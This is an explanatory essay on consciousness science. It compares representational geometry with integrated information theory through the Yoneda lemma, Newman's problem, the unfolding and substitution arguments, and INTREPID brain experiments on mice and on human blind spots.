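Defenders of geometry can respond in two ways. They can rely only on the order of the distances, as rank correlation does, or they can choose the measure that best predicts what the rest of the brain can distinguish. The first response does not help here, because the measures disagree about the order. The second gives a principled way to choose a measure, but it makes the geometry depend on causal facts about which areas use the patterns and how.

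IIT's proponents claim an advantage here. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi argue that the postulates of existence, intrinsicality and information leave only one acceptable way to compare probabilities, the measure behind intrinsic information. This gives a reason for using that formula other than the experimenter's convenience, although the theory's rules for normalising cuts and breaking ties require further argument.

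### What the Yoneda lemma needs

Supporters of the relational approach can appeal to the Yoneda lemma, a result from category theory, a branch of mathematics. Tsuchiya and Saigo proposed in 2021 that the lemma explains how comparisons can characterise a single experience. A category consists of objects and arrows between them. Every object has an arrow to itself, and an arrow from X to Y followed by one from Y to Z combines into an arrow from X to Z.

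The Yoneda lemma implies that two objects X and Y in a category are isomorphic, or interchangeable within the category, if the arrows from each object to X match the arrows from that object to Y one to one, in a way that respects how arrows combine. If experiences are the objects and the relations between them are the arrows, red's relations to all other experiences would determine it up to isomorphism.

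Similarity judgments do not automatically supply such arrows. Suppose an arrow means "looks the same as". One shade of red may look the same as a slightly lighter shade, and that shade the same as a still lighter one, while the darkest and lightest look different. The two arrows then do not combine into an arrow from the darkest shade to the lightest. Clark's procedure avoids this by treating two stimuli as having the same quality only if they look alike and match exactly the same other stimuli.

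Numerical ratings can form a generalised kind of category, with distances in place of sets of arrows. For that, each colour must be at distance zero from itself, and no detour may be shorter than the direct route:

d(X, Z) ≤ d(X, Y) + d(Y, Z)

If people rate red and orange as 2 apart, orange and yellow as 2 apart, and red and yellow as 6 apart, the ratings break this rule. Taking the square root of every rating would remove the violation, but nothing in the experience of colour seems to justify doing so.

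Even when ratings obey the rule, the lemma shows only that two colours with the same distance to every colour are at distance zero from each other. This identifies red for someone who already knows which points are orange and blue. Without those labels, symmetry causes the same problem as it did for the ring of hues. Kleiner's exact condition is that relations identify every point only if every mapping of the space onto itself that preserves all the relations leaves every point where it is.

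The lemma also requires an object's relations to all other objects in the category. If the category is meant to include all experiences, a table of 93 colours leaves out every sound and pain. The lemma also doesn't capture any feature of red that makes no difference to the arrows. Hendren and colleagues therefore treat a match in similarity relations as necessary for two experiences to be the same, but not as direct evidence that they are.

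Identifying something by its relations also does not show that it consists of them. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* compares this to the way chemists can characterise an element by how it reacts or the light it emits. Those relations identify the element, but the arrangement of its electrons explains why it has them. A proponent of IIT can therefore accept everything the Yoneda lemma proves.

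### Newman's problem

A more serious difficulty for purely relational theories goes back to the mathematician Max Newman's 1928 objection to Bertrand Russell's account of what we can know about the external world. In mathematics a relation is a collection of pairs or larger groups, so any set of things can have any structure, provided it has the right number of members.

A theorist can simply assign a distance of 5 between the smell of coffee and an itch, 12 between the itch and the sound of a bell, and 13 between the smell and the bell. If having the structure of the network's three colours only requires that some such relation exists, then these three experiences have it too, and the claim that experiences have this structure implies only how many of them there are.

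In *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, Kleiner argues that Newman's objection threatens any theory that describes experience by abstract structure. With human participants, researchers can say which relation they mean, because people know what it is for red to look more like orange than like blue. With an animal or machine that does not share our language, researchers can only specify the structure abstractly, so the objection applies in full.

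Hendren and colleagues think IIT can answer Newman's objection because it grounds the similarities between experiences in each experience's internal structure. But Kleiner uses IIT as his main example of the problem. IIT's algorithm yields a mathematical structure without an account of which felt features the components correspond to. Chalmers calls this the Rosetta Stone problem.

IIT has a good answer for the physical system. Listing A and B together does not make A influence B, and an experimenter can test whether setting A changes what B does. Distances between activation patterns are not arbitrary either, once someone has justified the choice of units and measure. The difficulty is in moving from the physical structure to the experience. For space, IIT's proponents name felt relations, such as one region lying inside another, and people can check whether their experience contains them,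 but for redness they name none. The claim that redness has the same structure as a kernel, IIT's proposed substructure for a colour, is then almost empty, because any collection of the right number of unnoticed parts could satisfy it.

Kleiner's solution relies on a definition from *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (Kleiner and Ludwig, 2023). A relation belongs to experience only if some felt property persists through changes in experience that preserve the relation and disappears in changes that don't. Felt inclusion seems to meet this condition, since it remains while a small region moves about inside a larger one and ends when the small region leaves. No felt property corresponds in this way to the distances that our theorist assigned to the coffee, the itch and the bell. The definition also stops theorists from attributing two incompatible structures to experience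 based on a single felt property, since some change would preserve one structure and not the other.

Kleiner acknowledges that the solution has a limit. It characterises a structure by its symmetries, and a structure with no symmetries still has none when further relations are added, so the test cannot distinguish the original from the enlarged version. Lyre's claim that a place in a quality space fully individuates an experience requires a space without symmetries. Kleiner's test is therefore least able to determine which relations are real in the very spaces where relations could identify every colour.

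### Explaining red with borrowed similarities

Because nobody can find parts in redness, Hendren and colleagues propose using the relational approach's data. Researchers would collect similarity judgments for hues, derive kernels from a model of the colour-sensitive cells, and look for the feature of the kernels whose similarities reproduce the judgments. They need the judgments because two kernels might line up in several ways, such as by brightness or saturation instead of hue.

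A kernel could have so many components that some feature of it would fit almost any set of judgments. The fit would be informative only if researchers selected the feature using some colours and then predicted judgments about others. Hendren and colleagues suggest that tastes and smells would show the method's value better than colours, because we know less about their similarities in advance. For instance, it is not obvious whether most people would find a dry red wine more like a sweet red or a dry white.

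Borrowing similarity data leaves the claim that redness has an inner structure without independent support, but doesn't refute it. Measuring temperature with a column of mercury likewise doesn't show that temperature is a length. The account of space starts from parts that people can describe, whereas a colour kernel would have to match only relations between colours. Someone who thinks colour consists only of those relations can reasonably ask what the kernel would add.

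### Distances between cause-effect structures

The two views would be compatible if experiences resemble each other to the extent that their cause-effect structures do, as Tononi and Boly propose. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi also allow for this, but add that finding the best way to compare such large structures is not easy.

IIT 3.0, the 2014 version of the theory, had a measure for the purpose, the earth mover's distance. It treats two distributions as piles of earth and finds the cheapest way to turn one into the other, where the cost is the amount moved times how far it travels. Kleiner and Tull (2020), in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, formalise how that version compares the building blocks of experiences. Each block has a position, x or y, and an intensity, r or s:

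distance from (x, r) to (y, s) = r × d(x, y)

If the positions are 5 apart and the intensities are 2 and 3, the distance is 10 in one direction and 15 in the other. Two blocks with the same position but different intensities are at distance zero. As Kleiner and Tull note, IIT's algorithm doesn't need a distance that obeys the usual axioms, but a table of similarities between colours would need more care.

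IIT 4.0 replaced the earth mover's distance with the measure behind intrinsic information, and Hendren and colleagues accept that this leaves no principled way to compare whole structures. Their candidate is Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which Kawakita and colleagues used to align different people's colour judgments without assuming that one person's red corresponds to another's. It looks for the matching T that minimises

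the sum of [ d(i, k) − d′(j, l) ]² × T(i, j) × T(k, l)

where d and d′ are the distances within the two structures and T(i, j) is the share of point i that goes to point j. The cost is low when pairs that are close together in one structure go to pairs that are close together in the other. Since this compares only pairs, it would miss relations among three or more distinctions, and Togashi and colleagues are extending it to include them.

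IIT does not guarantee that the resulting distances would agree with those between activation patterns. Fink and colleagues assume a mapping that preserves relations between neural states, but Kleiner points out that IIT's algorithm is not such a mapping. He compares the general situation to a computer game, whose code determines a visual scene without resembling it.

Mayner and colleagues nevertheless expect the diversity of a system's structures to track the diversity of its activity patterns closely, though not linearly, as long as its causal structure stays the same. They measure diversity by counting each different component once. A similar, simple distance adds up the integrated information of every distinction and relation found in only one of the two structures. For the copying loop, this distance is 4 ibits between states that differ in one unit and 8 ibits between states that differ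 in both, exactly four times the Hamming distance in each case.

The match is looser in the six-unit one-way ring. If all six units are ON, turning off the first and third changes the structure by about 5.7 ibits. If only the first unit is ON, turning it off and the third on also changes two units, but it changes the structure by only about 4.8 ibits because fewer relations change.

If both sets of distances matched people's colour judgments, the result would favour neither view, since IIT's proponents expect activation patterns to be a good guide to cause-effect structures within one brain. The result would be more informative if only one set matched. If only the activation distances matched, that would count against IIT's explanation of why red resembles orange, provided the measure and the model of the brain were sound. If only the structure distances matched, activation geometry would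 look like an imperfect substitute for cause-effect structure.

Agreement within each of two systems would still not show that they share an experience. In the inverting loop, the structures of two states are 2 ibits apart if the states differ in one unit and 4 ibits apart if they differ in both. These distances are half those in the copying loop, so the two sets of distances correlate perfectly, even though the copying loop has self-relations and the inverting loop has none. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi describe a similar case for meanings, in which one subject's whole space of meanings can be rotated onto another's even though the meanings are radically different.

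A defender of geometry would say that no difference in experience remains once every similarity matches. Distances between cause-effect structures can't resolve that dispute, because they leave out what each structure contains, much as distances between activation patterns leave out which unit does what.

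## Whether a difference in causal structure could ever be tested

The copying loop and the inverting loop have different cause-effect structures, so IIT implies that their experiences differ, while someone who thinks geometry is sufficient expects their experiences to be alike. An experiment could decide between these views only if the difference in structure had an observable effect that researchers could treat as evidence about experience. In 2019 the neuroscientist Adrien Doerig and three colleagues argued that theories like IIT can never have such evidence.

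### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, direct their criticism at causal structure theories, which hold that a system is conscious if its elements interact in the right way. Besides IIT, their main example is recurrent processing theory, according to which vision becomes conscious only when signals return from later visual areas to earlier ones. The argument has four premises:

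1. Experiments on consciousness rely on physical measurements, which ultimately depend on people's reports of their experiences.
2. For any recurrent system there are feedforward systems with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. If two systems have the same input-output function, no experiment can distinguish them without measuring their internal workings.
4. Researchers can't assume in advance that some measure of brain activity indicates consciousness, because they are trying to find out how the brain gives rise to it.

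If a recurrent network gives all the reports that a conscious person would give in an experiment, some feedforward network would give the same reports. A theory that requires loops for consciousness is false if that feedforward network is conscious. No experimental result supports the claim that the network is not conscious, and only someone who already believes the theory has a reason to accept that claim. Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are either false or outside science.

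The second premise draws on theorems showing that both kinds of network, given enough units, can approximate any input-output function as closely as one likes. Doerig and colleagues argue that stimulating the brain directly makes no difference, because a pulse from an electrode is just another input.

They illustrate the argument with a surgical implant that replaces the parts of a person's brain that process sound with a feedforward device that turns the same incoming spikes into the same outgoing spikes. The rest of the brain receives the same input as before, so the person still says that they enjoy the sound of rain. If a causal structure theory is true, then either the person must still hear the rain consciously, or they don't and no report could ever reveal the loss.

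Doerig and colleagues extend the argument to the character of experience. They start with a feedforward network that reports seeing a cat, and insert a recurrent network with the structure that IIT assigns to smelling ham. Further feedforward layers then undo the inserted network's effect on the signal. Only the recurrent network has integrated information, so IIT implies that the system smells ham while it reports seeing a cat.

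They object to identifying consciousness with the causal structure, but accept that measures of integration might still work well as indicators of consciousness in people. Brains have to fit inside skulls, loops save neurons, and efficient processing may simply go along with being awake.

### Whether the equivalence holds

The approximation theorems concern static functions, which assign one output to each input. In a 2021 seminar (abstract on World Wide), the psychologist Marius Usher argued that the theorems don't show that a feedforward network can also match how a recurrent network's activity develops over time. *Time consciousness* (2021) makes the related objection that the argument treats time as a series of separate moments. In the argument, a system receives an input at one moment and gives an output at a later one, so the recurrent and feedforward versions can differ in how they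 produce the output but not in when they produce it.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes two four-unit networks that show how much can depend on when one looks. In the first, which is recurrent, each unit tends to turn ON if an odd number of the other three are ON. The units follow this rule with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The second is a feedforward chain in which a coin toss sets the first unit and each later unit copies the one before it with a probability of about 0.697.

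After two steps, the first unit of the recurrent network is back in its starting state with a probability of about 0.578, and in the chain, the third unit matches the first unit's starting state with exactly the same probability. An experimenter who always waited two steps would find no difference between these outputs. After one step, however, the recurrent unit depends on the other three units and not on its own starting state, and the two networks' probabilities for the corresponding outputs differ by up to 0.477. After three steps, they differ by up to 0.074.

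Unrolling gives a closer match. *The price of knowing how a network computes* proves that a network of *n* units running for *T* steps has a feedforward counterpart with *n*(*T* + 1) units. The counterpart has zero integrated information in every state, and its last layer has the same probabilities as the original network after *T* steps. But the number of units soon becomes enormous. For a brain with 86 billion neurons, an hour of activity in one-millisecond steps would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ units.

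An unrolled network also has a limited number of layers, so it can't match the recurrent network forever. But the unfolding argument requires only that, for each experiment, some feedforward network would give the same results, and a longer experiment needs a network with more layers. Usher is right that the approximation theorems leave out timing, but unrolling restores the second premise for any experiment of limited length, at least for networks that change in discrete steps.

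### Networks that learn

The networks discussed so far have fixed connections. In a brain, activity changes the strength of the connections, a process called plasticity. *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument*, whose journal version appeared in June 2026, proves that a recurrent network with rapid plasticity is not functionally equivalent to a static feedforward network.

If a plastic connection starts with a strength of 1 and grows by 1 each time a signal passes through it, three inputs of 1 in a row produce outputs of 1, 2 and 3. A feedforward network with fixed connections that receives only the current input must give the same output each time, because it keeps no record of earlier inputs.

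The proof assumes that the feedforward network is static and that the plasticity is fast enough to affect perception during the experiment. Changes that take days would not distinguish the networks in a task that lasts a few seconds.

A supporter of the unfolding argument can respond by giving the feedforward network the whole series of inputs at once. A network that receives 1, 1 and 1 together can return 3. More generally, a plastic network's connection strengths are part of its state and change according to a fixed rule. An engineer could therefore unroll that rule too, by giving each layer extra units whose activations represent the connection strengths. The resulting network would be much larger and would again work only for a limited time. So plasticity rules out simply copying fixed connections into successive layers, but a large enough feedforward network could still give the same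 reports in a single finite experiment.

One could also let the feedforward network learn. But then a connection's strength would affect a unit's activity, which would in turn change the connection's strength. If connection strengths counted as units of the system under IIT, this would be a loop, and the network would no longer be feedforward in IIT's sense.

The paper concludes only that the unfolding argument gives no reason to stop investigating whether recurrence and plasticity matter for consciousness. Its proofs don't show that either is necessary.

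### Evidence besides reports

Other critics accept that two systems can give the same reports but deny that the reports are equally good evidence in both. Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun published an early reply of this kind. According to a SelfAwarePatterns summary, *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), they think the argument assumes a behaviourist and functionalist outlook, and they add an exception for consciousness to its premises. The third premise would then allow that two systems with identical outputs may differ in experience. They also think it fair to use what we know about the inside of a human head when comparing a person with a machine.

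Their reason is that a report doesn't by itself show that whoever makes it is conscious. As Paßler and Doerig quote them, the link between experience and report is "known to each of us by first-hand experience". I know that I am conscious when I say so, and I have good reason to think the same of other people because their brains resemble mine. That reason doesn't extend to a feedforward robot, which has the same outputs but not the same kind of brain. Niccolò Negro similarly argued in 2020 that a science of consciousness has to be built on evidence from humans, so a theory's implications for very different systems shouldn't count against the theory.

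This reply weakens the charge of circularity. Researchers could first test in people whether loops matter, then use the result to judge a robot, without assuming the theory. They already do something similar when they find that an involuntary eye movement goes along with what people report seeing, then use the movement in place of the report. The fourth premise only rules out trusting a measure before it has proved reliable. Still, researchers can only establish a measure's reliability in cases where experience and report agree. A person with the feedforward implant isn't such a case, even though nearly all of that person's brain is ordinary.

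Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that IIT undermines its own starting point. They argue that if the same reports can occur with any experience or none, experience has no effect on anything measurable, which they call "dissociative epiphenomenalism". IIT's axioms come from what people find when they reflect on their experience, but a feedforward copy of Tononi would write down the same axioms.

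IIT's proponents can reply that experience has effects even if a different causal structure could produce the same reports. The theory identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects, and in a brain the units that specify this structure help to produce reports. Similarly, a ball that breaks a window causes the break even if a stone would have broken it in the same way. But we can't tell from reports which causal structure produced them, just as we can't tell from a broken window whether a ball or a stone went through it.

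### The substitution argument

Doerig and colleagues argue that functionalist theories avoid the problem because they tie consciousness to what a system does. Global workspace theory, for example, requires information to become available throughout the system. A feedforward toy model can meet this requirement if each layer copies the information to the next and other networks read from whichever layer they need.

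Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the escape is an illusion and that the difficulty affects nearly every theory. They divide the data from an experiment, *o*, into two parts. From the reports, the experimenter infers an experience, inf(*o*). From measurements of the system's internal workings, the theory predicts a set of possible experiences, pred(*o*). The experiment counts against the theory if

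inf(*o*) is not in pred(*o*)

A substitution replaces one system with another that gives the same reports but for which the theory makes an incompatible prediction. Suppose a theory predicts an experience of red for one system and of blue for its substitute, and both report red. We infer the same experience from both reports, so at least one prediction must disagree with that inference. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if the internal data can vary independently of the reports, there are substitutions for every possible report. Then either the theory is false or every inference from reports is wrong. The proof doesn't depend on loops, and requires only that the theory doesn't make the same prediction about everything.

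A theorist might avoid substitutions by tying experience to whatever the system can report. Kleiner and Hoel's other theorem covers theories on which the reports determine the internal data used for prediction:

internal data = f(report data)

Such a theory's predictions can't conflict with the reports in any conceivable experiment, so unless the theory is already false, no experiment could refute it. They think this may apply to some versions of global workspace theory. If the workspace is just the part of the system whose contents the system can report, a prediction based on those contents will never contradict a report.

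In *No Substitute for Functionalism*, Ganesh (2020) responds that a broad class of "Level-1" functionalist theories has no substitutions. Level 1 usually means the function a system computes, rather than its algorithm or hardware. If experience depends only on that function, replacing the system with another that computes the same function doesn't change the theory's prediction. Such a theory avoids the first theorem, but the second applies if we can identify the function only from reports. Substitutions remain a problem for functionalists such as Chalmers, who require the right internal organisation as well as the right outputs.

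Kanai and Ma also require the right internal organisation. They reply to the unfolding argument by saying that an unrolled system matches the original only in its inputs and outputs.

*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) applies the dilemma to computer programs by comparing a program with the shortest one that computes the same function. If a theory's predictions for the two differ, it must be wrong about one of them. If they never differ, the theory depends only on a program's function, which makes it trivial by the paper's standard. The subtitle describes continual learning as necessary for consciousness. This is a much stronger conclusion than that of *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument*, which presents plasticity as a "lenient dependency", a middle case in which internal workings and reports constrain each other without one fixing the other.

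The first theorem relies on the assumption that the same report supports the same inference, whoever or whatever gives it. Someone who trusts reports only from humans can reject this assumption. Kleiner and Hoel object that this would make the behaviour of an animal in pain worthless as evidence against a theory on which the animal feels nothing. They add that substitutions may be possible within a human brain, for instance through magnetic stimulation. The objection about animals is strong against ignoring other species altogether, but weaker against giving their behaviour less weight the more their brains differ from ours.

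Kleiner and Hoel also explain why physics doesn't have the same problem. Someone relating temperature to the motion of molecules can measure the temperature with a thermometer and the motion by a separate method. In consciousness research, data about the experience come from the physical system, as do data about the system itself, and no instrument responds to the experience directly.

### When the geometry matches too

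The original argument requires only that inputs and outputs match, so two networks that satisfy it could still have different representational geometries. Matching the geometry as well removes one way to tell them apart. Suppose an engineer builds one device with the copying loop and another with the inverting loop, and gives each an output layer that undoes one step of its loop. The engineer then sets the units in both devices to the same input and lets each loop run for one step. For the input 01, the copying loop moves to 10, and crossed wires in its output layer turn this back into 01. The inverting loop moves to 00, and its output layer uses B as the first digit and the opposite of A as the second, which also gives 01.

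The two devices now give the same output for every input, and the distances among their internal patterns are the same before and after the step. Their cause-effect structures still differ, because only the copying loop has self-relations. The two devices together are a small version of the cat and the ham, with matched geometry.

*System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) examines networks in which each unit copies one other unit, or itself, with some noise. When all the units are in the same state, differently wired networks can have the same probabilities for every next state and still differ in how integrated they are as a whole. The simplest case compares the noisy copying loop, in which two units copy each other, with a pair of equally noisy self-copiers. If both units are ON, the probability that both will be ON at the next step is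 0.81 in either network. The probabilities of the other next states also match, so an experimenter could not tell the networks apart by repeating the trial from that state.

| What matches | Example | What can still separate the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs and distances | Copying and inverting loops with corrected outputs | Recording individual units |
| Outputs and every pattern in a run | A loop and its unrolled version | Fixing one physical unit for several steps, or running past the last layer |
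| Probabilities of every next state, from one starting state | Noisy loop and noisy self-copiers, both ON | Setting the units to another state |

Learning could also distinguish the members of some of these pairs. If a connection grows stronger whenever the units at both ends are active, practice would change A's influence on B in the loop but not in the self-copiers, which have no connection from A to B.

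In *Do Or Do Not. There Is No Be*, O'Reilly-Shah (2026) discusses two neural systems with identical activity at one instant but different wiring. An experimenter can detect the difference only by disturbing the systems and waiting for their responses. He takes this to count against IIT's claim that consciousness depends on what a system is and not on what it does, since every entry in the transition probability matrix describes what the system does after an intervention. That doesn't follow, because a system can have a causal power before anyone tests it, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. His point about plasticity is more troublesome, because if every experience changes the connections, the matrix changes slightly from one moment to the next. A proponent of IIT can recalculate the structure each time, but an experimenter needs many trials to estimate even one row of the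 matrix, and the brain may change during those trials.

An intervention can show that two networks have different causal structures, and nobody in the debate denies that. But even complete knowledge of the wiring would not settle whether the networks also differ in experience. The unfolding argument concerns the inference from the first difference to the second, which seems to require reports.

An exact match in neural activity makes IIT harder to test. Suppose a visual area affects the rest of the brain only through its activity. If surgeons changed the area's connections without changing its activity, the rest of the brain would receive the same signals and the person would say the same things. IIT predicts that the experience would change anyway, but the person could report something new only after the activity began to differ. A functionalist could then explain the new report by the new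 activity.

The claim that geometry is sufficient is easier to test, because equal distances don't guarantee equal reports. Suppose a change in connections left the distances between an area's patterns unchanged, but the person now judged two spots to be further apart than before. Someone who thinks those distances fix the experience would not have expected this. They could attribute the new judgement to the areas that receive signals from it, since rotating the patterns preserves their distances but changes those signals. The experimenter would have to rule out this explanation. If the result held up, it would count against geometry without favouring IIT over functionalism, because a functionalist also expects some changes in wiring to affect experience.

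### The same argument against geometry

Theories based on geometry, such as those Fleming and Shea discuss, also predict experience from something inside the system. Braun and colleagues' elephant-shaped network shows that the distances between internal representations can change while the outputs stay the same. A geometric theory's prediction could therefore change while the system's reports stayed the same, which is a substitution by Kleiner and Hoel's reasoning.

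Paßler and Doerig offer the most developed defence of activation patterns, and Doerig is also the first author of the unfolding argument. They argue that a neural structure can explain people's similarity judgments only if it affects those judgments in a way that preserves its structure, so that small neural differences lead to small differences in what people report. The rest of the brain must therefore use the distances between activation patterns.

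A good match between the geometry of a brain area and the quality space does not show that the geometry affects the person's judgments. Suppose the patterns for similar colours overlap in the visual area V4, but the next stage passes on only the strongest signal. Orange would then be as different from red as from blue at every later stage, and the geometry in V4 would contribute nothing to the person's judgments. Paßler and Doerig note that researchers have proposed such a mechanism for colour.

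They argue that causal structure fails their test because it can change without affecting reports. Someone could add loops that have no influence on later processing, inhibit neurons that are already silent, or remove connections that aren't in use. The first example is weak against IIT 4.0, since a loop that sends nothing back to the complex isn't part of the complex. The other two examples are stronger, because IIT predicts that disabling silent neurons changes the experience. But those neurons are silent only for the current stimulus. Disabling them can change the responses to other stimuli, which can change the person's later similarity judgments.

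The same examples are also a problem for some geometric theories. If the look of red depends on every pattern the area could produce, disabling neurons that are silent while someone sees red changes the experience of red without changing the person's current report. Defenders of geometry also have to exclude units with no outgoing connections, which requires examining what each unit influences.

If the geometric theory counts only the distances that the brain uses, it has a closer connection to the evidence about colour than IIT does. Similarity judgments can show that a proposed geometry is wrong, whereas IIT hasn't yet derived a structure for red that anyone could compare with such judgments. The advantage is smaller for space, where IIT's proponents can appeal to what people say about regions and their overlaps. But if "used" comes to mean no more than "reflected in the reports", the geometry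 follows from the reports and no experiment could refute the theory.

The defence also means giving up the claim that matching distances are sufficient. Paßler and Doerig compare a two-dimensional space for colour, with axes for red-green and blue-yellow, with a space of the same shape for emotion, with axes for pleasantness and arousal. The two could have identical distances, but one concerns how things look and the other how a person feels, because they connect differently to the rest of the brain.

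## Brain experiments that bear on the choice

According to IIT, changing how neurons in a visual area can affect one another should change experience, even if their activity stays the same. INTREPID, a group of neuroscientists who defend rival theories of consciousness, has designed experiments that approximate this change in living brains. Most of them concern the experience of space, for which IIT has a far more developed account than for colour. Other researchers look for signs of a cause-effect structure in recordings of brain activity, without altering the brain.

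### Inactive and inactivated neurons

According to IIT, an inactive neuron (silent but able to fire) can contribute to experience, while an inactivated neuron (unable to fire) does not. Spike recordings look the same in both cases.

The copying loop remains a complex when both of its units are OFF. If an experimenter holds B OFF, B stays OFF whatever A does, so A no longer affects anything, and B can no longer make a difference to A. No complex remains, so IIT implies that there is no experience, even though both units are OFF at every step, just as before.

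Comparing responses to several stimuli doesn't reveal the difference either, provided the experimenter disables only neurons that the current stimulus leaves silent. Imagine four neurons in a row, each of which responds to light at its own position. Light at the first position produces the pattern 1000, and light at the third produces 0010, so the patterns have a Hamming distance of 2. The experimenter disables the last three neurons when the light is at the first position, and all but the third neuron when it is at the third. Neither pattern changes, so the distance is still 2. The intervention therefore leaves the dissimilarity matrix unchanged, although it alters the neurons' causal powers on every trial.

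If the distances among a brain's actual responses fix its experience, the intervention should make no difference to that experience. Malach's version of the geometric view allows for a difference because he counts every pattern an area could produce, and disabling neurons reduces that range.

### Disabling silent cortex in mice

*Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics* (Takahashi, Pontes Quero and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment of this kind in mice. The experiment is part of INTREPID, an adversarial collaboration in which proponents of competing theories design experiments together and commit to predictions in advance. According to the project's funder, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, the theorists may not change a prediction once an experiment has started, and a second laboratory will repeat each experiment (*Testing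 Integrated Information Theory & Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness (INTREPID)*, 2025).

IIT's two rivals in INTREPID both hold that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory input and correcting errors in those predictions. Neurorepresentationalism, developed by the neuroscientist Cyriel Pennartz, explains consciousness through rich representations that the brain builds from several senses at once. Active inference, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, ties consciousness to actions that reduce uncertainty, including shifts of attention. Neither is a theory of representational geometry, so the collaboration tests the geometric view only indirectly.

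In the mouse task, two small striped patches appear for 200 milliseconds, one on each side of the animal's view. The mouse has to use the positions of both patches to judge which side the midpoint between them is on, then lick a spout on that side. For example, if the patches are 34 degrees to the left and 106 degrees to the right, the midpoint is 36 degrees to the right, and a lick to the right earns a drop of milk.

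The left primary visual cortex (V1) handles the right side of the view. The experimenters use a virus to give neurons there a protein that silences them under red light. They first map which part of left V1 responds to each patch. During the task, they project red light onto the rest of left V1 while the patches are visible, leaving an unlit margin of about a quarter of a millimetre around the responding part. At most a third of trials include the light, and on those the mouse gets milk whichever way it licks, so that the rewards don't bias its choices.

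IIT's proponents predict that the right side of the mouse's visual space will collapse, even though the neurons that respond to the right-hand patch still work. The mouse should then lick left, towards the only patch it still experiences in a place. Takahashi and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with trials in which the correct response is to lick right. A mouse that normally licks right on 70 percent of these trials and left on 20 percent might, with the light on, lick right on 35 percent and left on 50 percent. It would not respond on the remaining trials.

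Few cortical neurons are completely silent, so the experiment compares three levels of background activity. In the "minimally active" condition, firing among the neurons to be disabled is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the "virtually inactive" condition, they fire a little, but too little to measurably affect the areas that V1 projects to. With "normal background" activity, they do affect those areas. In pilot recordings from two mice, a grey screen produced the minimally active condition, a black screen the virtually inactive one, and static visual noise the normal background. Silencing V1 reduced activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which V1 projects to, only with the visual noise.

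The theories make these predictions for the trials on which the mouse should lick right:

| Background activity | IIT | Neurorepresentationalism | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally active | More left licks (high confidence) | No change (high) | No change (medium) |
| Virtually inactive | More left licks (high) | No change (medium) | No change (medium) |
| Normal background | More left licks (high) | More left licks (medium) | A change in either direction (low) |

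IIT's prediction has a problem in the minimally active condition, because behaviour can change only if activity does. If the light removes no spikes, it is unclear how the mouse's licking could change. A shift towards left licks would suggest that a few of the neurons were firing after all, and a theory based on activity could then explain the result.

Comparing the three levels helps with this problem. If the effect grew with the amount of background activity the light removed, the loss of activity would be the natural explanation. An equally large effect at all three levels would be much harder to explain that way and would be strong evidence for IIT.

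Takahashi and colleagues warn that finding no effect should not by itself count for or against any theory. The light might fail to silence every neuron it reaches. It also spares the higher visual areas, which are too small to target reliably, and IIT allows that these areas might support a coarser experience of the missing space. To reduce this risk, the experimenters use the smallest patches that the mice can reliably see.

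This experiment comes closest, of those discussed here, to testing cause-effect structure, because it directly alters neurons' power to affect one another. But nobody will calculate the structure before and after the light, and the experimenters have to infer what a mouse experiences from which way it licks.

Data collection was at an early stage in February 2025. *A Multimodal Approach for Spatially Selective Cortical Inactivation in Head-Fixed Mice*, a 2026 conference poster from the University of Amsterdam, reports that projected light can inactivate chosen parts of V1 with a resolution of about 0.3 millimetres and change how mice respond to what they see. It demonstrates the technique but doesn't test the theories.

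### Distances across the blind spot

Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina. The patch of V1 that corresponds to the right eye's blind spot receives signals from the left eye, neighbouring neurons and higher areas, but none from the right eye. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, ’t Hart et al., 2026) describes an INTREPID experiment to test whether this gap in the input affects how much space people experience at the blind spot.

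Participants wear glasses with one red and one green lens so that experimenters can show a stimulus to one eye at a time. In one task, participants judge the distance between two dots, either on opposite sides of the blind spot or in a comparable region nearby. In the others, they judge the size of circles and the curvature of a path of motion. The stimuli stay more than one degree away from the blind spot's edge, because the brain tends to fill in the blind spot when a stimulus touches it. An eye tracker stops any trial on which the participant looks away.

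IIT's proponents note that less cortex corresponds to the blind spot than to other parts of the visual field of the same size. If the experience of space is a structure that this cortex specifies, less cortex could mean less experienced space, and dots on opposite sides of the blind spot should look closer together than they are. Friston's theory predicts that people will judge the distance correctly on average but less consistently, because the brain has poorer samples from that region. Pennartz's theory predicts little or no distortion, because the brain can rely on the intact regions around the blind spot.

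Earlier experiments offer little support for IIT. They found only small distortions around the blind spot, or none, and the researchers concluded that the brain compensates for the gap. Abbatecola and colleagues expect any effect to be small and plan to test 32 participants in each experiment, more than is usual in this field.

The connection with cause-effect structure is also less direct than in the mouse experiment. The patch's neurons can still fire, for example when the other eye drives them, so they are inactive rather than inactivated, although Abbatecola and colleagues describe the patch as "non-activatable" for the eye with the blind spot. IIT's prediction therefore depends on the anatomical assumption that the lateral connections in this patch differ from those in the surrounding cortex. If people showed no distortion, IIT's proponents could give up that assumption and keep the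 theory.

### Distances across damaged cortex

Damage to the visual cortex rules out that reply, because dead neurons cannot fire under any circumstances. The damage leaves a cortical scotoma, an area of the visual field in which the person sees nothing with either eye. Many patients do not notice it at first. *Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception* (Haun, Monai and colleagues, 2026) explains that, according to IIT, patients don't see a blank patch because the distinctions and relations that made up that part of their visual space no longer exist. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* adds that the regions on either side should be "sewn together", which would warp the space around the scotoma.

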